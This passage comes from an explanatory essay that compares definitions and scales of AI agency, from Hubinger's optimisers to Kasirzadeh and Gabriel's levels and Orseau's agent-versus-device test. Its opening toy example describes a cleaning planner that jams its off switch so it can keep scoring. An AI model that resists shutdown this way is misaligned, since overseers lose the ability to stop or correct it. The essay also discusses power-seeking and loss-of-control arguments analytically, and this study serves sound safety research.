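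So far, the example shows only a badly chosen score. It also shows instrumental convergence if we add that someone will switch the cleaner off after the fourth step unless it has spent one step jamming the switch. The cleaner can collect at most 2 units if it leaves the switch alone, but it can collect 4 if it jams the switch, because it then has seven steps left for other things. A planner whose model includes the switch will therefore jam it, while one whose model omits the switch will keep dumping until it is switched off.

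The result also depends on the goal. If the score counts clean squares over all eight steps, the planner can clean both squares by the third step. No new dirt arrives in this world, so the squares stay clean whether or not the machine is running. The planner scores 14 either way and gains nothing by jamming the switch, so premise 3 is false for that goal in this world.

### Four definitions compared

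In a world of two squares, foresight and a switch were enough to produce resistance. Writers trying to identify dangerous real-world systems usually require more, but they disagree about what to add.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues were studying whether training could produce a system with an objective of its own. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends only on how a system works. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designers did the searching. A route-finding program would seem to qualify, although nobody expects one to resist shutdown.

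Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, proposed a list of six traits in 2020:

- self-awareness, meaning that the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning, meaning that it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, meaning that it judges them by the value of their outcomes
- scale, meaning that distant and long-term effects influence its choice
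- coherence, meaning that its parts all work towards the plan it has chosen
- flexibility, meaning that it changes the plan when circumstances change.

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation device has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. He finds Hubinger and colleagues' definition promising but doubts that "explicitly represented" is clear enough, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. This is a serious problem if the definition is used as a test of danger, because humans are the best-known planners that seek power to serve other goals, and a definition that might exclude them could also exclude a machine that works similarly.

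In a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, Joe Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models are reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. This last property is close to premise 4, but it concerns power in general rather than an off switch.

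In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also name three properties: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Its affordances are the actions open to it, and so the changes it can make. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

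| Clause | Hubinger and colleagues | Ngo | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Objective explicitly represented inside | Judges plans by their outcomes | Pursues objectives | Prefers some outcomes to others |
| Planning | Internal search | Considers many plans, some of them long | Makes and executes plans | Implicit planning is enough |
| Model of itself or its power | Not required | Understands that it is part of the world | Understands what power would lead to | No separate clause |
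| High ability | Not required | Not part of agency | Beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | Intelligence, in degrees |
| Ability to act | Not required | No separate clause | Executes its plans | Affordances, in degrees |
| Other | None | Scale, coherence, flexibility | None | A persistent state that keeps track of the goal |

The most important disagreement is in the planning row. Hubinger and colleagues require a system to actually run a search. Bengio and colleagues say a neural network that proposes a chess move instantly can rely on learned behaviour that performs "a form of implicit planning". Under premise 5, the system compares its possible actions, and these writers would probably disagree about what has to happen inside a network for that to be true. The narrow view covers many systems that run no visible search if implicit planning counts, but otherwise it may miss systems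 that perform well without search.

The goal row raises another difficulty. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a definition has to say which goals count as the system's own. Hubinger and colleagues look for the goal inside the machine. Ngo distinguishes the goals that a designer or training process selected for from the system's own goals, and gives game-playing programs as probable examples of skill without understanding. Bengio and colleagues look for a preference that does not follow from the evidence alone. This criterion matters most in their argument that some very intelligent systems would have no goal.

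### Why a pure predictor might have no goal

Bengio and colleagues propose a system, Scientist AI, that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to account for observations. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

They argue that training such a system purely for accuracy leaves it nothing to prefer. Weather forecasting shows why. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8, the system forecasts a probability q, and its score is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to whatever happened. Its expected score is

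0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q).

This comes to −0.592 at q = 0.6, −0.500 at q = 0.8 and −0.545 at q = 0.9. The best forecast is the true chance, so the system would lower its expected score by exaggerating to influence anyone. If its designers make the score on rainy days count double, the best forecast becomes 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.2) ≈ 0.89. Bengio and colleagues regard such extra weight as a preference, because it is an arbitrary choice that the data did not require. But their example fits their definition awkwardly, because a forecaster that overstates the chance of rain isn't trying to make it rain.

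Forecasts that affect what they forecast are a bigger problem. A prediction that a candidate will win an election might persuade enough people to support her that she does win, and a prediction that she will lose might discourage them. Either forecast could then be accurate, so the system would help decide the result by choosing which one to give. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system instead about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything. They admit that only perfect training would guarantee the single best answer, and that any real network will be an approximation.

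Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. But companies usually train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which typically makes them goal-directed. Even without that extra training, a language model learns to imitate people who have goals, and a prompt that states a goal can make it continue the text as someone with that goal would.

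### Dangerous systems that lack a trait

Each clause added to a definition excludes more systems, so lists like these may leave out systems that should count. Ngo describes a program that plays the stock market very well without understanding how it affects society. It could gain a great deal of power without self-awareness or the goal of seeking power. A predictor with no goal could help someone else design a weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also covers dangers that don't require any single system to behave badly, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

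The three traits can also be spread across several parts. Suppose a user writes a goal, and a program repeatedly queries a predictor for what an agent with that goal would do next and carries out each answer. The predictor supplies the intelligence, the program supplies the affordances and the user supplies the goal. A tester who examined only the predictor would not find all three traits, but the whole assembly has them.

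Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident, and they suggest using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. Because agency comes in degrees, they would also restrict both goals and affordances, even though they think removing one property should be enough. They say that preventing misuse also requires laws and security measures, and that narrow AI systems might collude. Their claim about the three properties therefore covers most cases of humans losing control to a single AI system, which is only part of what they worry about.

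Ngo replies partly by focusing on AI that seeks power, as a means or for its own sake, and mostly setting aside AI that gains power without aiming at it. He also calls his list of six traits a starting point and sees no reason why they all have to be in one neural network, so a group of systems can have them collectively. Carlsmith's report is likewise about AI that seeks power, and he doesn't present his three properties as a test for every danger from AI.

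These replies defend the argument well, because a claim about planners doesn't become false when other machines are also dangerous. They are weaker as a defence of using a list like this to decide which systems to examine, since an inspector who looked only for planners would have passed both MCAS and the stock-market program.

Such a rule would also have to apply to the assembled system, not only to the model, and someone would have to recheck the system after each change. A predictor that satisfies none of the lists today could become part of a system that satisfies them next month, without further training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that customers will keep paying to turn tools into agents, because people would rather have a system that increases customer satisfaction than one that sends a single email on command.

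### Verdict on the four test systems

The narrow view implies that a thermostat is not the kind of agent that matters, because it does not search, has no model of the future and does not understand that it exists. None of these writers discusses the thermostat here.

They disagree about the frozen game-playing policy. Ngo says that game-playing systems like this are probably competent without understanding their objectives, which puts them outside his definition. Bengio and colleagues say that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and they accept implicit planning. We can infer that they would still not consider the policy dangerous, because it can only make moves on a board. For Hubinger and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether the network searches internally. The policy presumably lacks strategic awareness, so it would fail Carlsmith's test.

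A chatbot that answers one message is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues say that the training companies give chatbots typically makes them goal-directed, but they also require a persistent state to keep track of a goal, and this chatbot keeps nothing after it replies. Ngo says that a question-answering system could work without planning or without consequentialism. Most such chatbots would therefore fall outside the concern, though someone could later run the same model in a loop.

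The language-model agent with tools is the only one of the four that might satisfy every list. Bengio and colleagues state that a loop around a language model can make it goal-directed even if the model alone is not, and this agent's tools give it many affordances. Whether it meets the other criteria has to be inferred and depends on the particular system. To fit Carlsmith's definition, it would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power and understand what that power would lead to. Hubinger and colleagues would need evidence that it searches internally, which a written plan does not provide.

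## The case for treating agency as a matter of degree

Most of the traits that defenders of the narrow view list come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues say the same of agency itself, and Ngo attributes a little consequentialism to a satellite navigation device. Other writers start from this idea and ask how agentic a system is, usually on several scales, rather than whether it is an agent.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, have a practical reason for declining to give a yes-or-no definition. Academic fields understand agency so differently that discussions of it often end in confusion, and they want to discuss harms. They list four characteristics instead, which the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, later adopted. The more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency it has:

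- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

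Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type queries, click on results, read the papers, look through their bibliographies and write down what matters. A more agentic system, given only the topic, would search the web and put the review together itself, as OpenAI's WebGPT could already do to some extent. The user no longer says how to do the job or steps in between searches, so the system scores higher on at least the first two characteristics. The user saves effort but loses control, and Chan and colleagues add that the user would not even be able to specify which papers were relevant.

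They use the word "agency" because of that loss of control, and they argue against the view that a computer system's designers control everything it does. They also distinguish agency from bugs, since a system can cause unforeseen harm without any programming mistake if nobody specified how it should do its job.

### Numbered scales

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI took a similar approach the same year in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They see no clear line between "agents" and systems such as GPT-4. They define a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and treat each part of that definition as a separate component. A system that answers questions about both law and programming handles more complex goals than one that only sorts the questions by subject. One that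 plays any board game expertly handles more complex environments than one that plays only chess. A human customer-service worker adapts better to unusual requests than a rule-based program does, and a car that can drive itself under certain conditions needs less supervision than an ordinary car.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further and number the levels. They compare seven definitions of "agent" from computer science, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, and derive four dimensions from them. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Their autonomy scale adapts one that engineers use for self-driving cars. In the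 table below, the principal is the person or group the system acts for.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one automated task | Pursues one goal directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a complex sequence of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
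| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | Does everything itself in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most kinds of human mental work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates goals of its own and interprets vague ones | All human mental work |

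Efficacy depends both on how much a system can change and on where it operates. A simulated environment is a closed world that can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people, who decide what to do with its output. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly. A system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0 in all three.

| Effect on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
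|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we number the rows and columns from 1 to 3, each entry is the row number plus the column number minus 1, so a step towards the physical world exactly offsets a step down in power. Slight control over physical objects, moderate influence through people and complete control of a simulation all score 3, although they seem to have little in common. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and say that some uses may need different weights.

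They keep the four dimensions separate because each calls for a different safeguard. A system with little autonomy may need only occasional review, while one with a lot may need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity determines how hard it is to check the system's work. Someone can compare an automatic summary with a human-written one, but a long plan that balances several aims is much harder to judge. Generality determines whether rules for a single industry are enough.

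This partly answers the complaint that an inspector who looked only for planners would have passed MCAS. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not score MCAS, but it had one task and one simple goal, so it would presumably get a 1 for both goal complexity and generality. But it could move an airliner's stabiliser far enough to cause a crash, with no human in between. That suggests an efficacy of at least 4, the level they give to Waymo's self-driving car, so an inspector using these scales would have had a reason to look at MCAS.

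### Autonomy with little agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a part of agency, but a system can have autonomy without agency. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots run for long periods without a human operator, and so are highly autonomous. Yet the robots stay inside the factory and affect only what they are making, so Chan and colleagues conclude that they "do not have agency".

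The factory robot example shows that working without human intervention is not enough for agency, but it fits their own list of characteristics badly. They say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, so the robot should score high on that characteristic. It also acts as if someone had designed it to achieve an objective. If agency is a matter of degree, the robot ought to have at least a little. They deny it agency because its actions have no effects beyond the intended one, but that isn't one of the four characteristics, and it is true only while the robot works properly.

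Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency from autonomy differently in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so a system with more tools can have more agency. Autonomy is the extent to which a system is designed to work without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may be highly autonomous if it runs in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore choose how much autonomy to allow a system, whatever its abilities. They describe five levels of increasing autonomy, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

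Whether a common safety measure reduces agency depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose a company changes its shopping agent so that the user has to approve every purchase. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, the agent has lost autonomy but kept its agency. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, it has become less agentic, because autonomy is one of the things they measure.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also wants an account that allows detailed comparisons between systems. He uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. By autonomy, he means that a system can start acting by itself. A highly autonomous system must also rely more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. Cats meet both conditions, but ChatGPT fails the first because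 it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy because it works out its answers independently once prompted. They and Dung agree about what the chatbot does and disagree only about what "autonomy" means.

### When neither system is more agentic

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four real systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, resembles the frozen game-playing policy. ChatGPT-3.5 resembles the chatbot that answers one message, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools resembles the language-model agent. The fourth system is the Waymo car. They do not score a thermostat, so the first row of this table is inferred from their scales. A thermostat does one automated task, directly makes small changes to the physical world, and pursues one goal directly.

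| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat (inferred) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The matrix gives extra credit for acting on physical objects, so the thermostat gets the same efficacy score as Claude with tools, which can control a web browser and other software. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is not tied to physicality, so their scale would not give the thermostat this credit.

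We can call one system more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on all four dimensions in the table and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude with tools is more agentic than ChatGPT-3.5, because it scores higher on three dimensions and the same on generality. But AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on everything else, so neither is more agentic than the other. The rule leaves five of the ten pairs in the table unordered, including Claude and the Waymo car.

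Adding up the scores would rank every pair, but the ranking would depend on the weights. With equal weights, the Waymo car scores 14 and Claude scores 13. If generality counts three times as much as each of the other dimensions, Claude scores 19 and the car scores 18. The levels are also only ranks. Even equal weights need justification, because nothing shows that going from 1 to 2 in generality is as big a change as going from 3 to 4 in autonomy.

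Dung accepts this consequence, saying that his account does not presuppose that we can always meaningfully ask which of two systems has more agency, since each may be more agentic in some respects. Chan and colleagues' phrase "increasingly agentic" still makes sense when a new system scores higher than the old one on some characteristics and lower on none, roughly as happens when a review-writing system replaces a search engine. The phrase makes less sense for AI as a whole, because AI includes systems as different as cars and chatbots.

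Regulation could be harder if some systems can't be ranked against each other by overall agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, then using the results to limit agency and price insurance. A regulator could set a separate limit for each dimension, but an insurer has to charge one price and would need some way of combining the three measurements.

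A ranking also depends on which dimensions are on the list. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, require three things for what they call functional agency. A system must generate actions that move it towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They describe five examples, and if we rank the descriptions by the hierarchies they set out, the examples happen to form a single line:

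1. A thermostat reacts to the current temperature. It has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt.
2. A language model keeps track of the conversation and adapts to it, but its model consists of correlations between prompts and responses.
3. A self-driving car also models what steering and braking will do.
4. A robotic gripper models what its movements will do to an object, and changes its own parameters after it succeeds or fails.
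5. A human can imagine what would have happened otherwise and change strategy altogether.

So the gripper ranks above the language model, even though it only picks things up. The three conditions cover how a system connects its actions to their results, but not the range of things it can do. If generality were added, the systems would no longer fall in a single order, because the language model would rank above the gripper on that dimension. The lists of dimensions also vary in length. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses eight, including degrees of freedom and influence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, suggests thinking in terms of several dimensions instead of looking for a canonical definition. But someone still has to choose the dimensions, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of a definition.

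### Where the scales start

Several of these writers treat agency as a matter of degree but still draw a line near the bottom of the scale between agents and everything else. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency is a spectrum and include the thermostat in their table, but say their definition excludes it because it cannot adapt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something is not an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence its environment. Whether the thermostat gets a 0 or a 1 for goal complexity therefore depends on whether it has a goal, which is the question the scales were meant to avoid.

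Dung says that a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if describing it as having one helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. Dung doesn't discuss thermostats, but they would probably qualify because they do maintain a state.

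A high level of goal-directedness requires what Dung calls goal-directed control, which is roughly planning by expected utility. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, but it doesn't represent the outcomes those actions might bring about. Dung therefore keeps something close to the distinction between planners and reflex agents, but treats it as a step within one dimension of agency rather than a test for being an agent at all.

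A vague lower end of the scale does little harm when deciding how closely to inspect a system, because nobody needs to agree on whether a thermostat scores 0 or 1. The instrumental convergence argument, however, applies only to planners that can foresee being switched off. The Waymo car scores 4 on three dimensions, but this does not show whether it is such a planner. A high score on all four dimensions may be a good reason to check, but an inspector would still have to look for the properties that the narrow view describes.

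### Whether agency is a quantity at all

All of these scales treat agency as something a system has. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue from sociology and anthropology that this is a mistake. In their view, agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, in social situations, so researchers should ask when people start treating something as an agent, not how much agency it contains. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

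Some of their evidence comes from languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can show whether a speaker regards someone as the one who acted. They also cite an experiment in which some people who talked to ChatGPT came to see it as an agent and others did not. If agency depends on who is judging, a single agency score for a model makes no sense.

The status also involves accountability. Other people can praise or blame an agent for what it does, ask for its reasons, and hold it to its duties. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions from the 1990s for these elements, including those of Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser. All six referred to an agent's control over its behaviour, but only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. He thought an agent might owe another a favour in return for help.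 Timaite and Castelle say that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rely uncritically on definitions like these, and criticise Chan and colleagues for describing an increase in agency without defining agency.

They think the mistake is convenient for AI companies. A company that persuades the public that its product is increasingly an agent may be able to blame the product when something goes wrong. They would prefer governments to license particular uses and decide who is responsible for them. California has done this with self-driving cars, and has both granted and withdrawn permission to operate them.

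Chan and colleagues had already answered an earlier form of this objection, which held that AI agency is a myth that hides the people responsible. They agree that developers, companies and regulators remain responsible, and say that calling a system agentic does not shift any of that responsibility to the machine. Employers, for example, can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, although nobody denies that the employee acted. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who assume AI agency is impossible may not notice when they are handing decisions over to AI systems.

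Their distinction is coherent, but whether people will respect it is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents mostly held developers responsible, not the AI system. Timaite and Castelle mention research in which people looked for a human to blame after a robot caused harm. This is some evidence against the fear that the word "agent" will shift blame. But survey respondents, unlike a company facing a lawsuit, have nothing to gain from blaming the machine.

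Responsibility can also get lost without anyone blaming the machine. Shavit and colleagues imagine that a user outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others. To prevent this, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. That rule would work the same way whatever people called the assistant.

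Timaite and Castelle are right that agency does not belong to a model alone. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, point out that the same language model can summarise articles or support clinical decisions, with very different risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that a system's profile changes when a company gives the model new tools or puts it to a new use. Agency can still be measured, just as engineers can measure the load on a bridge even though it depends on the traffic. How long a system works without supervision and what it can change in that time are facts about the system in its setting, and they don't depend on whether anyone calls it an agent.

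The criticism works better against the idea that a system has a single overall amount of agency. The scores on the scales lead to the same conclusion without any claim about social attribution, because they give no overall order between AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5.

### Verdict on the four test systems

On the degree view, the thermostat has little agency or none. Only Miehling and colleagues discuss it, and they exclude it. We can infer a similar result from Chan and colleagues' list, because the thermostat affects the room directly but doesn't plan, and its designers specified every response.

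The frozen game-playing policy has some agency in a very small world. Its profile would be close to AlphaGo's, except that AlphaGo also searched through future positions. Dung says chess programs are goal-directed in the minimal sense. He also credits systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, with minimal planning, because they learn to make moves that help only later. The policy would therefore count as planning a little even if nothing inside it looks ahead. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would not count such a policy as an optimiser.

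Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of ChatGPT-3.5 applies almost directly to the chatbot. They describe a system that has moderately complex goals, handles a wide range of tasks, and has influence only through its readers. Dung says that language models without additions lack even minimal efficacy, because they only produce text.

The language-model agent with tools has the most agency of the four, based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. An agent that can work through hundreds of steps by itself might score higher. Claude at least equals the other three on every dimension and beats each of them on some, so it ranks first under any choice of positive weights. The scores alone don't rank the thermostat, the policy and the chatbot against each other, so which one an inspector should examine next depends on the danger. It would be the thermostat if the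 worry is overheating, for example, or the chatbot if the worry is bad medical advice.

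## The case for calling a system an agent when a goal best predicts it

In Dung's minimal sense, whether a system has a goal depends only on whether it is useful to describe it as having one. Decades earlier, Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on much the same idea, and computer scientists have since turned it into formulas. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that a goal predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. This can be tested without looking inside the system, which helps when the system is a neural network containing billions of numbers.

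### Three ways to predict what something will do

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we predict from what something is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps and we have to go back to physics.

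When we take the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. This often works when the other stances are impractical. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but anyone who plays chess can assume that it wants to win and usually narrow its next move to about half a dozen plausible ones.

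Dennett had introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). By 1981 he was claiming that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance really does have beliefs. He argues that the intentional stance has to give us new predictions, because otherwise it would work for everything. For example, we could predict that the lectern in his lecture room will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

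Attributing goals to a thermostat is a little more useful than attributing them to the lectern. If we suppose that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will turn the boiler off once it "believes" the room has reached 20. But an engineer who understands the wiring can predict this just as well, and Dennett calls the intentional description a handy crutch for people with less mechanical aptitude. He also doubts that the thermostat's beliefs are about very much. The same control mechanism, attached to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism makes its states about heat.

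Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for any other job, and eventually he is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He calls the ordinary thermostat, at the bottom of this range, as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment.

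In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test, that a goal should group together behaviours that the underlying mechanisms do not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to these behaviours but absent from the animal's other behaviour. The goal of finding food does group them together. A thermostat would seem to fail this test, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does.

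### A probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. To describe a system as a device is to state its input-output rule directly. To describe it as an agent is to state the goal that it optimises. Any system can be described in both ways, so they ask which kind of description makes its observed behaviour more probable:

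1. Take a large set of possible input-output rules and give each a weight. The weighted average of the probabilities they assign to the system's actual actions is M_d.
2. Take a set of possible goals and work out the best actions for each. Assume that the system usually takes one of the best actions but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The average over all the goals and mistake rates is M_g.
3. Before looking at the behaviour, give "device" and "agent" a probability of ½ each.
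4. Apply Bayes' rule, which gives

P(agent | behaviour) = ½M_g / (½M_d + ½M_g) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, a rule has to pick a move for each of 24 situations, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Treated as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, one for each balloon.

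The table gives their results as negative log likelihoods. These are the natural logarithms of M_d and M_g with the sign reversed, so a lower number means a better prediction. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Heads straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
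| Takes a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Follows walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the triangle that heads straight for a balloon, M_d = e^−18.16 ≈ 0.000000013 and M_g = e^−11.31 ≈ 0.00001225. The probability that it is an agent is therefore

0.00001225 / (0.00001225 + 0.000000013) ≈ 0.999.

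A system doesn't have to behave perfectly to count as an agent. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The triangle still counts as an agent, because a system without the goal of reaching that balloon would have been unlikely to get there.

The method can strongly favor one description even when both predict poorly. For random movement, giving each of the four moves a probability of ¼ would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula still gives a 92% chance of a device, because it has to divide all the probability between "device" and "agent".

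The results also depend on which descriptions the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule about turning at walls explains the wall-following triangle's behaviour without any goal, although it is tempting to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the comparison did not test that description.

In a more striking case, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns away towards another. The device description scores 64.49, where lower is better. An agent description scores 92.14 if it allows only one goal throughout, but 30.30 if it allows occasional changes of goal. Allowing these changes therefore shifts the odds from about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device to about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent, although the triangle's moves are the same.

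Choosing the weights is difficult too. For a fully general version, Orseau and colleagues consider every possible program and give one of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. But some of those programs are planners, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, which limits how far the evidence can favour "agent". They could penalise programs that take a long time to run, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This may work, but the observer then partly decides in advance how easily something counts as an agent.

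### Why a network that only reacts can count as an agent

Orseau and colleagues say that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without the full program's search through future positions. The network can be described as a device, which mostly means giving a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or as an agent that wants to win at Go.

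They contrast it with a stone and a thermostat. "It wants to reach the ground" describes a falling stone poorly because it doesn't explain the curve of the fall, which Newton's laws predict directly. They put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule ("if the temperature is too low, start heating") is about as simple as its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

On this view, whether something is an agent doesn't depend on how it chooses its actions. The reflex vacuum cleaner and the forgetful planner respond identically to every input, so they must get the same probability of being agents. Hubinger and colleagues' definition separates them, because only the planner searches through possible actions.

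The argument about AlphaGo is informal, however, because nobody can calculate the best move in most Go positions. In the grid world, Orseau and colleagues could calculate the best move towards each balloon. A poor player who knows only that the network's goal is to win will be bad at predicting its next move, but can still predict that it will beat them. Dennett regards this as a strength of the intentional stance, which often predicts the outcome correctly without predicting the details.

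Lauro Langosco and colleagues later used the comparison between agents and devices to define goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but gives a score instead of a choice between two descriptions. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does.

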